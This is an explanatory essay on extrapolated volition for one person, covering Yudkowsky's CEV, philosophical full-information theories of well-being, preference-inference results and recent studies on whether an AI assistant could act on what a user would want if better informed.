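# Extrapolated volition for one person: can a personal assistant act on what you would want if you knew more?

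## What is a single person's extrapolated volition?

A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want after certain specified changes, such as knowing more, thinking for longer or having character traits they wish they had. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), while asking what goal to give a machine far more intelligent than any human. He proposed that the machine act on the points where the extrapolated volitions of all humanity agree, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Philosophers had by then spent more than a century asking whether what is good for a single person is whatever that person would want if they were better informed. That question is now also a practical one, because an AI assistant that keeps a person's diary, reads their mail and spends their money can act either on what the user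 says or on an estimate of what the user would say if they saw things more clearly.

Yudkowsky explains volition with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he wrongly guesses that it is in box A, which is empty, and asks for box A. Box A is both his request and his choice, since he would also take it if both boxes stood in front of him. (Requests and choices can differ, as when someone asks a friend to hide the biscuits and then goes looking for them.) His volition, though, is for box B, because it holds the diamond. A person's volition, in this sense, is what they would want if their mistakes were corrected.

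Yudkowsky gives four descriptions of what goes wrong if a helper hands Fred box A. Fred will be disappointed. He will look back and wish he had picked the other box. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and named box A only because of a guess. If he had known the facts, he would have asked for box B. All four are true in this case, which is why it feels so easy. In other cases only some of them are true, since people sometimes don't regret a mistake, either because they never find out about it or because it changed what they care about.

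A helper that knows Fred's volition must also decide how to act on it. It could advise him to ask for box B, open both boxes, hand him box B, move the diamond into box A without telling him, destroy box A with a flamethrower, or let him choose the wrong box so that he chooses more carefully next time. These options differ considerably in how much they leave Fred to decide.

### The 2004 formula

To infer what Fred would want from facts about him, we need a rule, or extrapolation procedure. Yudkowsky calls it "the dynamic" and points out that giving a process this name doesn't guarantee that it works. Someone could use the name for a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. Yudkowsky's formula for CEV is his attempt to describe, in terms he admits are poetic, what a good procedure would do.

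The boxes illustrate the first part of CEV's definition, our wish if we "knew more". "Thought faster" covers cases where only the thinking improves and the facts stay the same. Suppose someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate setup of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought would see and prefer a simple way using three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to include thinking better as well as faster.

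The next clause, "were more the people we wished we were", is harder. It relies on second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away has a second-order desire against it. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and someone must stop him. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that the explanation is a rationalization. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill, that he hopes one day to hate nobody, and that this hope would grow stronger as he matured. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his plan. So the killing is Fred's decision but not part of his volition. The reasoning is persuasive, but it depends on evidence that no one has about a real person. A friend who knew Fred well might suspect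 the hatred, but would still be guessing about what he would think without it.

These clauses all make sense for one person. But "had grown up farther together" needs other people, because the procedure must model how human beings would influence one another as they matured. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person you would become by making every decision "alone in a padded cell". This clause matters even when extrapolating only Fred's volition. Most people change their minds partly by talking to others, so anyone extrapolating Fred must decide whom the imagined Fred talks to, if anyone.

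The phrase "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" concerns agreement between people. Yudkowsky has in mind weighing wishes by strength and clarity, so that a strong and settled wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused one held by 60%. The phrase about extrapolation that "converges rather than diverges" concerns choices humanity has not yet made, where the AI should keep options open. One person faces undecided choices too, so this phrase can also apply to an individual. The last part of the formula, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted", applies our wishes to the extrapolation itself. Before working out what Fred's volition favors, the procedure has to determine which of his desires he wants it to count, and it may even end up rewriting itself.

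Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a reference website about AI, gives a later account of Yudkowsky's view. It lists three directions of extrapolation for an individual: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more "reflectivity", meaning self-knowledge and to some degree self-control. In its example, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes the motive is kindness. They would drop the campaign if they saw a printout of their own emotions, full of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes. The article acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control which other parts, and more information alone does not obviously answer that.

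### Spread, muddle, distance and coherence

Extrapolating a person's volition may not yield one definite wish. Yudkowsky proposes some rough measures of how badly it can fail to do so, and says he expects better ones to replace them.

Spread is how much the possible results of extrapolating a person's volition differ. Someone torn between living in Detroit and living in Salt Lake City might choose either city after more thought. Adding the person's wish to be a better person can reduce the spread, if a nicer version of them would predictably move to Australia. It can also increase the spread, because doubt about what kind of person to become affects many other decisions.

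Muddle is contradiction within what a person wants. In Yudkowsky's example, you would not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but you would complain indignantly if you did not get one. A helper could not please you even if it foresaw both reactions.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. The distance is short when a traveler asks for the six o'clock flight but agrees at once that nine is better on hearing that no train reaches the airport that early. At medium distance, a person would need long education and argument before the wish looked obvious in retrospect, as with Fred's change of heart about Steve. At long distance, the wish is incomprehensible to them. When spread and muddle grow too large, Yudkowsky wants an early AI of this kind to stop guessing and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

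What "coherent" can mean for one person is less clear, and Yudkowsky's own statements differ. The 2004 essay defines coherence as "strong agreement between many extrapolated individual volitions", so on that definition the word doesn't apply to Fred alone. But in a later comment quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky said that an AI run on a single extrapolated human should act only on the coherent parts. Where that person's reflection could reach several different conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable paths open to all of them and not pick one itself. He also denied in that comment that an extrapolated volition must be coherent.

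In both uses, coherence separates what an AI may act on from what it should leave alone. For one person, the coherent part would be the wishes that come out much the same under any reasonable way of extrapolating (low spread) and that do not contradict each other (low muddle). This definition is usable, but the coherent part may be small.

An example from Arbital shows how extrapolated volition might work. A diner prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these preferences, but the diner is still fairly easy to help. A helper could offer all three toppings at once and see which the diner takes, work out which one the diner would enjoy most, or explain the circular preferences and ask again. The helper could also leave the toppings to the diner and make sure the pizza isn't poisoned, since the preference for unpoisoned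 pizza is coherent. It would be less helpful to serve green peppers because they are the helper's own favorite, or to serve pepperoni because it would taste best to the diner, if the diner is a vegetarian. The pepperoni would satisfy a real liking but override a commitment the diner cares about more.

Everyday use often blurs the distinction between one person's extrapolated volition and that of many people. According to LessWrong, people often say "CEV" for what an idealized version of one person would want, and the 2026 essay *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* uses the term that way throughout. In the essay, Putin can learn any fact and make himself wiser, and he no longer has to fight to stay in power. Freeing him from that fight changes his circumstances, which the clauses about knowledge, thought and character don't clearly cover. Anyone extrapolating what a person would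 want has to decide whether to also remove circumstances that shape those wants, such as debt or fear.

### Older versions of the idea

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, reached a version of the idea by criticizing regret as a test of what is good for a person. In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he points out that a man may never regret conduct that was bad for him. Some conduct changes people's desires so that they come to prefer their lesser good, and such a man may live out his life as "a contented pig", unaware of the better life he has missed. To avoid this problem, Sidgwick says, one would have to define a man's future good on the whole as what he would "now desire" if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. "Now" means that the test uses the desires he has before the conduct changes them.

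The American political philosopher John Rawls put more weight on deliberation, suggesting in 1971 that a person's good is the plan they would choose after carefully considering, in light of the relevant facts, what carrying out each plan would be like. He also gave the name "reflective equilibrium" to the state in which such reflection might end, where a person's particular judgments and general principles fit together after the person has adjusted each to the other. Someone who believes that promises bind absolutely, but also that it is right to break one to save a life, has to give up one of these beliefs before reaching it.

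Peter Railton's 1986 version fixes a problem with simpler ones, which define a person's good as whatever a fully informed version of that person would want for itself. A visitor lost in a strange city has good reason to want a map, but a fully informed version of the visitor already knows the way and wants no map. The simpler definition therefore implies that a map would be no good to the lost visitor. Philosophers call this error the conditional fallacy: the imagined condition changes what it was supposed to reveal. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes his solution, which is to imagine A+, a version of the actual person A with full information, unlimited powers of imagination and no defects in reasoning about means and ends. The question is then what A+ would want A to want, if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances. A+ serves as an adviser to A, so what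 A+ wants for himself no longer matters. Philosophers still dispute whether this works; Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, is a recent critic.

Railton's theory concerns what is good for a person, but a person's volition can include more than their own good. A parent with full information might still want to give up sleep, money and a promotion for their child. An assistant that considered only the parent's own good would get the parent's volition wrong.

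These accounts also differ in whether they define a person's good or describe how to find it out. Sidgwick, Rawls and Railton offer definitions. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* defines what is right, for a person at a given moment, as the result of extrapolating that person's mind, whether or not anyone can ever do the calculation. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, who call a single person's extrapolated volition "personal CEV", treat it as a technique by which an AI could learn, with reasonable but imperfect accuracy, what is of value to someone. The version they sketch uses a parliament of simulated selves.

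Most of the philosophical literature was written to supply a definition, but an assistant needs a method, and different objections count against each. A definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, so one good counterexample can refute it. A method can be useful even if it fails in strange cases. But someone must be able to carry it out with the available evidence and have some idea how often it goes wrong, which a definition doesn't require.

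### From a superintelligence to an assistant

Yudkowsky proposed CEV for a superintelligence, not an assistant. He imagined that the superintelligence might start from a complete readout of a person's brain, and he thought anyone attempting the job with ordinary programming would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". According to Arbital, CEV is not meant for the first advanced AI anyone builds, and suits only builders who are already extremely confident they can align a system with complicated goals.

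Yudkowsky also considered giving each person their own extrapolated volition, but rejected it as a starting point. Separate individual volitions could never revise the rules about how they interact or who counts as an individual, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. This objection has force against an AI that sets the ground rules for everyone, but little force against an assistant that works for one user under laws and institutions that other people can still change. A related worry does apply to the assistant, which is that extrapolation can only develop what is already in the person. Yudkowsky observes that the mind of a six-month-old may contain no wish to become an adult, so extrapolating from the infant alone could lead to an outcome no parent would accept.

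A personal assistant in 2026 is typically a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, connected to its user's accounts. It remembers details between conversations, such as a peanut allergy, a sister's birthday or a plan to change jobs. It gives advice on anything from a rash to a mortgage and, with permission, sends messages, makes bookings and pays for things. Its evidence of what the user wants comes almost entirely from their requests, their choices and what they have told it about their hopes, because it can't read their brain.

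The simplest policy for such an assistant is to do as it is told, and for most errands that works. It fails when the user doesn't know a relevant fact, as when Fred asks for box A. Arbital gives the example of someone who asks for orange juice without knowing that the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous. A more ordinary case is a user who asks the assistant to book the usual hotel for a conference that has moved to another city. Obedience does keep the user in charge, which is a serious advantage, and Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should not extrapolate past the point where a friend would readily agree.

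An accurate prediction of what a person will do can miss what they would want if they knew more. A perfect prediction of Fred's behavior is that he will take box A, and it contains nothing about the diamond. Recommendation systems have long treated clicks as a sign of what people like, but clicks don't reveal second-order desires either. A person who reads celebrity gossip every night and wishes they could stop leaves much the same record as a person who loves it. The problem of Sidgwick's contented pig also applies here. If a system's suggestions gradually change its user's tastes, the user may come to click happily on whatever it offers and regret none of it, and the record of clicks will then look like success.

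## How could an assistant work out what a person would want?

Predicting that Fred will open box A doesn't tell an assistant how to help him, but a model of why he will open it might. Yudkowsky sketches a method based on this idea in a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay about personal CEV. He compares the problem to programming a computer to play chess. A philosophy student might advise the programmer to have the machine make wise, well-informed moves that won't later turn out to be bad. The advice is correct, but the programmer can't compute a move from it. The programmer needs something like a test for checkmate and a way to search for moves that lead there. Similarly, an assistant can do little with "what she would want if she knew more" until someone turns it into a procedure.

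In Yudkowsky's procedure, the AI first observes a person and builds a model that predicts their decisions. It then separates the model into what the person values for its own sake and what they believe about the world. Finally, it replaces those beliefs with its own, which should be more accurate, and runs the decision again. In his example, someone reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An accurate model predicts that they will drink it. If the AI corrects that belief in the model but leaves the desire for water unchanged, the model predicts that they will put the glass down.

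### A worked example

Suppose a user has a meeting in another city and asks her assistant to book the flight. In the assistant's model of her, arriving on time is worth 300 (dollars, say). The flight costs 80, and she thinks it has a 0.9 chance of arriving on time. The train costs 150, and she gives it a 0.95 chance. The model scores each option by multiplying the chance of arriving on time by 300 and subtracting the price:

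- Flight: 0.9 × 300 − 80 = 190
- Train: 0.95 × 300 − 150 = 135

The flight wins, which matches her request. But the assistant has found a report that air traffic controllers will strike that day, and it puts the flight's chance at 0.3. It leaves her 300 alone and scores the options again:

- Flight: 0.3 × 300 − 80 = 10
- Train: 0.95 × 300 − 150 = 135

So the corrected choice is the train. The figure for the strike needn't be exact, since the train is better whenever the flight's chance is below about 0.72. But the assistant's beliefs have to be more accurate than hers. If the controllers settled yesterday and the report is a week old, the correction leaves her 55 worse off than if the assistant had simply obeyed.

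Yudkowsky also suggests letting the modeled decision run longer and adding self-knowledge to the model, which both go beyond correcting beliefs. Even correcting beliefs requires more than it seems to.

### The same request, explained differently

The user never supplied the numbers used in the calculation. She only asked for a flight, and other numbers would fit that request just as well. Perhaps she heard about the strike at breakfast and also gives the flight a 0.3 chance, but asks for it anyway because the meeting is a formality and arriving on time is worth only 50 to her. Then the flight scores −65 and the train −102.5. (Both scores are negative because they leave out what she gains from making the trip, which is the same either way.) On this reading she has made no mistake, so replacing her beliefs changes nothing and the assistant should book the flight.

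Knowing her beliefs wouldn't be enough either. If she thinks the flight has a 0.9 chance of arriving on time and the train 0.95, she will ask for the flight as long as punctuality is worth less than 1,400 to her. Once the assistant allows for the strike, the train is better only if punctuality is worth more than about 108. Her request is consistent with values above and below 108, so the assistant can't tell from it which option she would want if she knew about the strike.

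Observing more of her choices would help narrow down what she wants. If she paid an extra 120 last month to avoid a connection that runs late half the time, being on time seems to be worth at least 240 to her. But this assumes that she knew how often the connection ran late, and that last month's appointment mattered about as much as this one. Interpreting each new choice requires its own assumptions about what she was thinking.

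Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing a person's behavior is not enough to work out what they want. They describe a person using a reward function, which gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all the person's false beliefs, biases and lapses of memory. Even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, which is unrealistic, every reward function would fit the evidence, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and simply does what the person does.

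Whatever an AI does based on what it infers, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't rule out the silly explanations by preferring simple ones, as scientists do. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and some of the silliest explanations are among the simplest. The traveler might want nothing and ask for flights out of fixed habit. She might want, at each moment, to do exactly what she is doing, and so ask for the flight for the sake of asking. Or she might want to do anything except what she is doing, and choose badly every time. Each of these adds only a few lines of code to a full description of her behavior, and no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest such description.

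The explanation her friends would give is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of what those people wanted would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that silly explanations are short, but that sensible ones are long is a conjecture they only give reasons for.

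Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. The traveler could have reversed values, so that punctuality counts as −300 and she likes spending money, and always pick the option with the lowest score. The flight would then score −190 and the train −135, so she would ask for the flight, just as before. Accounting for the strike changes the scores to −10 and −135, so she would take the train, and the four steps give the same answer as they did with her ordinary values. But an assistant that also corrected her habit of picking the lowest score would conclude that she wants the flight, since −10 is the higher score. This ambiguity is harmless while the assistant corrects only her factual beliefs, but becomes serious once it also corrects her reasoning.

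Yudkowsky regards the first step, prediction, as straightforward in principle, and all of these explanations predict equally well. The difficulty is in the second step, which he introduces with the word "suppose". He also grants that a model accurate enough to predict a human would be very messy, and that getting coherent advice from it is hard.

### Assumptions that would help

An observer needs assumptions about people to choose between the explanations, and behavior alone can't supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern which wants are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. A common one in machine learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually pick what is best for them but sometimes make random mistakes. This assumption fails when the mistakes are systematic. If someone makes the same mistake every day, a system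 built on it infers that they like the result.

Economists have used a narrower assumption. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a method by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who assume that people prefer more money to less and a likelier prize to a less likely one. Under that assumption, a person's choices between bets reveal their beliefs. If the most the traveler would pay for insurance that pays 100 when the flight is late is 10, she thinks the chance of a late flight is about 0.1. So she hasn't heard about the strike, and the second reading of her request was wrong. Where a person's beliefs differ from the actual frequencies, Kőszegi and Rabin treat the difference as a mistake and work out what the person would have chosen without it. This is very close to Yudkowsky's method, except that an explicit assumption now supports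 the second step.

An assistant can also ask her whether she knows about the strike. This relies on people mostly reporting their beliefs correctly, which is a safe assumption for flight times but much less safe for motives. Fred, for example, sincerely believed that he wanted Steve dead for the good of others.

Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing confidently. She calls. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he holds those cards. The two explanations give her opposite values in this hand. No assistant can inspect a human brain to see which is right, but if Alice were a program, we could check whether her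 code estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, provided the names in the code mean what they appear to mean.

People guess one another's wants with some success, and often agree on who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. A language model trained on human writing has probably learned many of these assumptions, and is unlikely to infer that a traveler wants to be late. The theorem is therefore a smaller obstacle for such a system than for one that starts without them. But people's assumptions also vary. In one study, Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behavior differently. Even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

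### Is there a settled preference to find?

Even with good assumptions and plenty of evidence, the assistant may find that the traveler has no single value for punctuality. In a 1990 experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and then named the prices at which they would sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, so one of the prices seems to be mistaken, but the experiment doesn't show which.

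In such cases, many behavioral economists try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning power and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a shell of faulty psychology, and assumes that removing the shell would reveal the agent's preferences. They find no psychological basis for such an agent, and they doubt that removing the faults would always leave a definite preference.

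Their test case is Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't determine which is better, he still feels Joe's pull toward whatever is at the front and can follow it without breaking any rule of reasoning, so his choice can also depend on the layout of the counter.

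The traveler could be in the same position. On Sunday evening, thinking about the meeting, she might value punctuality at 300. On the payment page, with the prices in large type, she might value it at 100, even if she knew about the strike both times. At 300 the train is better, but at 100 the flight is better, with a score of −50 against the train's −55.

This objection applies to her values but not to the correction of her beliefs. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, such as when a household pays more for identical electricity because the price lists are confusing. The prices provide a standard independent of the household's judgment. The strike also provides one, since the traveler's feelings don't affect the flight's chance of being on time.

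The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what a person would prefer without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then health matters more to him than sweets, and his considered preference is for fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *On the Econ within* (2016) that Joe's regrets also depend on context. Their Joe cares about his health, but also about small pleasures, and he thinks people can be too strict with themselves. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking him which regret reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when asked.

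A different defense defines a person's corrected preferences as those of the nearest version of that person whose attitudes are consistent, without appealing to psychological processes or an inner agent. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and still intends to take the cake, his attitudes conflict, and giving up the cake is a small change that would make them consistent. But relaxing his intention to stay healthy may be an equally small change, in which case the definition doesn't settle what he would choose.

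Infante and colleagues make the stronger argument about cake. It implies that some questions about what a person would want have no answer, but not that every such question lacks one. If the traveler's figure for punctuality varies between 200 and 400 with her mood, the train is still the right choice across that range. The variation matters only if the figure crosses 108. For such cases, Infante and colleagues propose a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. An adviser adjusts inconsistent evidence to fit a usable model, without claiming to have discovered what the person really prefers. A doctor might do this with the conflicting survey answers of a patient who is now unconscious. An assistant could adopt 300 as a working figure and tell the traveler that it has done so.

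### Inferring motives from behavior

Researchers have begun to build systems that attempt parts of this. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to infer why people do what they do on their computers. The program takes screenshots as a person works, and language models turn these into short descriptions of what the person did. A model then looks for descriptions that recur or conflict, first within each day and then across days, and proposes motives that would explain them. From one participant's records, the program inferred that she acts decisively when helping others but avoids decisions about her own career. An earlier system, which the team used for comparison, recorded that she was applying for PhDs.

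Nine people rated statements about themselves from both systems, giving 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. The inferred motives averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, and the earlier system's statements averaged −0.37. The motives scored somewhat lower on accuracy, 1.30 against 1.72, but that difference could be due to chance. In a second study, 12 other people let the program observe them for at least four days, then rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed for 35 of their tasks. Half the proposals drew on the inferred motives and half only on facts about the task. The proposals based on motives scored 4.60 for meeting underlying needs on a scale from 1 to 7, and the others scored 3.84. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

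These results are encouraging for a small study, but they concern only part of the second step. The system infers what motivates a person now, but it doesn't identify their false beliefs, correct them and work out what the person would then decide. The ratings also measure whether a description seems accurate to the person it describes, and people can recognize themselves in descriptions that are wrong. One participant thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion, which shows that the participant found the conclusion striking but not that it was correct.

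The system also made errors. It treated one participant's cooking with friends as a problem because it competed with his research. He agreed that the two competed but not that anything was wrong. His screen activity could show the conflict, but the judgment that research should win was a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which he did not share. Another participant found several statements skewed because the system had observed her only during spring break.

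### Asking people to reflect

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, get their evidence from conversation instead. In their main study, 21 people taught a system what they meant by "respectful" behavior. Each person watched a computer-controlled character gather apples on a small grid where other characters had their own orchards, and explained whether it was being respectful. A language model then guessed which features the person was relying on, suggested others they might consider, and asked for their reaction. Seven of the 21 changed their minds enough to go back over the examples. The system next asked about the case where its prediction was least certain, then used the whole conversation to judge new cases.

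Participants also labeled 50 cases themselves, so the researchers could compare the system's judgments with theirs. The system scored 68%, where guessing would score 50%, and a version without the reflective dialogue scored 59%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and the scores were 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. Reflection seems to help, but even with it the systems got about a third of cases wrong. In the car study, a simple neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels reached 79%, though the dialogue used only six examples. The experiments used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old as of 2026, so a current model might do considerably better.

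This is closer to extrapolation, because people did change their views as they thought. In the first study, their definitions of respect often began with simple rules about territory and grew more complicated as they saw harder cases. But the system only predicts what someone will say after about 15 minutes of reflection on examples it picked, not what they would think after learning much more. Several participants also revised their definitions because of features the system suggested, and they labeled the test cases afterwards, so part of the improvement in the comparison may have come from people moving toward the system's guesses.

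Neither study tests whether a system can recognize that a person has no settled preference. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?*, argue that a home assistant should track this. It should distinguish guesses based on what people generally like from guesses based on the user's own record, and missing evidence from real variation in what the user wants. Asking the traveler could improve the estimate of 300 if it is an average for business travelers, but one more question probably won't help if she has named many different figures in similar situations. An and colleagues propose this but report no experiment, so how well an assistant could tell the two cases apart is still unknown.

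## How much would full information settle?

The traveler lacked one fact, and learning it settled her choice. Suppose another user, Helen, who is 36, asks her assistant whether she should have a child. Her partner would be happy either way, she likes her job, and she feels pulled in both directions. The assistant can find out what childcare costs in her city, how her employer treats parents and how the chance of conceiving falls with age. It can also work through arguments that would take her weeks on her own. Under the first two clauses of Yudkowsky's formula, "knew more" and "thought faster", she would have all of this and much more, but it would help her decide only if what she wants depends on it.

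### Mistakes about means, conflicts among ends

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists eight cases in which someone seems to be wrong about what to value and would change their mind under better conditions. In the first, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot without consciousness. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. Alfred's mistake is about means, because he wants to make a conscious animal happy and taking a robot to the park doesn't do that. The method that moved the traveler from the flight to the train would work for him too.

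Carlsmith thinks Alfred's case is basically the only one of the eight that is so straightforward. Betty is passionate about a cause, and would reject the feeling if she knew it came from a desire to impress a friend. She could learn this fact, but plenty of people discover that they took up medicine or the violin to impress someone and carry on happily. The discovery would change Betty's mind only because of what she already thinks about such motives. Harriet wants a colleague to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't, and she may not be missing any facts.

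Suppose Denny knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would give the money away. It is unclear whether he lacks knowledge, since he already has the relevant figure. He could also picture thirty years of evenings at the piano, so counting only the first exercise as "knowing more" already favors the charity. Ernesto, trapped by a boulder, will die unless he cuts off his own hand, and he can't face it. If he could reflect calmly, he would want himself to do it. Few people would disagree with the calm Ernesto, but Carlsmith asks why, in general, what people want when calm should count for more than what they want in the heat of the moment, which can't be settled by the facts.

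The remaining three cases test "thought faster". Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she will pay $10 each time to swap her ticket for one she prefers, three swaps bring her back to her original ticket with $30 less. Thinking would show her the problem, but she could fix it by dropping any one of the three preferences, and each choice would leave her with a different favorite city. Carlsmith stipulates that she would put New York first. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit when the money could save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ in any important way. He would give up the third belief. Someone else could just as logically give up the second and start donating. Cindy, who wants people's average happiness to be as high as possible,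 would switch to maximizing the total once she saw what maximizing the average implies, though maximizing the total has awkward implications too.

More thought is therefore better at finding conflicts than at resolving them. Carlsmith's explanation draws on David Hume, who held that reason can find the means to our ends but can't supply the ends. If a person can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts they have today, they won't be able to work it out from the full set of facts either. Helen's assistant can tell her how many free evenings she would lose by having a child, but not how much a free evening should matter to her compared with having a family.

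### Why information should count at all

David Enoch, another philosopher, raises a more basic difficulty. If a person's desires are what make things good for them, it isn't obvious why anyone should improve the desires first. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to check the battery.

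Sobel (*Subjectivism and Idealization*, 2009) argues that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the actual thing. A woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants a marriage that isn't available. The same reasoning applies to someone who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want it but would love it. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers clean the taster's palate and vary the order of the flavors. They don't need a view about which flavor ought to win, because they only want the taster to find out what each one is like.

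This is a good reason to value information, and it also shows what kind is needed. Sidgwick asked for a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting the desired thing would be like. Helen would need to know what her own life would be like with a child and without one, which she could not learn from statistics about sleep loss.

### Lives that have to be lived

Fifteen years earlier, Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had argued that it is hard to see how anyone could have such a forecast for every life open to them. His argument goes roughly as follows:

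1. On the theory he is attacking, the best life for a person is the one their fully informed self would choose for them, and full information includes what each possible life would be like.
2. Some lives can be judged only by living them.
3. Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.
4. So the informed self can't learn about all the lives by living them one after another, because the earlier ones would distort the later ones.

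Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who wanted to compare all their possible first kisses could experience only one of them without having kissed anyone before.

He thinks the most plausible way around this is amnesia. The idealized Helen lives a whole life as a mother, forgets it, lives a whole life without children, and so on through every life open to her. At the end, all her memories return and she compares the lives.

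Sobel objects that remembering a life is different from living it. The Helen who wakes with a thousand lifetimes in her head has an outlook that none of the earlier Helens had. She remembers that her daughter's first word delighted her, but the delight may now seem trivial, or seem to belong to a stranger. She may then be unable to judge that life properly, though she lived it in order to judge it. Sobel also argues that the process might drive her insane. We could require the idealized self to be sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to Helen to set the standard for her would go mad, leaving no suitable judge. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related remark that the limitations this theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, a woman with one life and a few fertile years left may care about some things partly because she can't have them all.

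Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with cases where information plainly helps. In one, someone who wants to see a man hanged changes their mind on learning that he is the defense attorney. But Loeb rejects full-information theories, partly on practical grounds. Learning enough would take lifetimes, and repeating the same experiences might leave the learner so bored or bitter that their judgment reflected that mood more than the lives being compared.

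Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, discusses choices that would make us into different people, such as choosing between a religious life and a secular one. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, separates two arguments. The first is that a person may not care what their informed self wants. For example, if someone who freely points out her friends' faults has no empathy, her informed self would still need it to understand how much this hurts them. She may care no more about that self's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares about a chocolate lover's order. The second argument is that a fully informed self could not exist. Choosing a life of sympathy over a life of obtuseness changes a person's tastes, unlike choosing peach ice cream over licorice. Anyone able to appreciate both lives fully would have to be so adaptable that they had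 no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments don't apply to theories that require less than full information, which matters for an assistant because it will only ever have partial information to offer. Muehlhauser and Williamson make a similar point about Sobel, since a method, unlike a definition, can tolerate some error. Helen's mother can't compare the two lives perfectly either, but her advice may still be worth having.

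### Having a child

The philosopher L. A. Paul makes a similar argument about single decisions, and her best-known example is having a first child. She calls an experience transformative when it teaches a person something they couldn't have learned without it and also changes what they care about. Cath's *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* sets out the two premises of Paul's argument. The first is that nobody can know what such an experience is like before having it, just as a scientist who has never seen red can't know what seeing red is like, however much she has read about color. The second is that a person who doesn't know what an experience is like can't know its subjective value, which Paul defines as the value of what it is like to have it. So Helen can't decide by comparing the subjective values of her two futures, because she can't know one of them.

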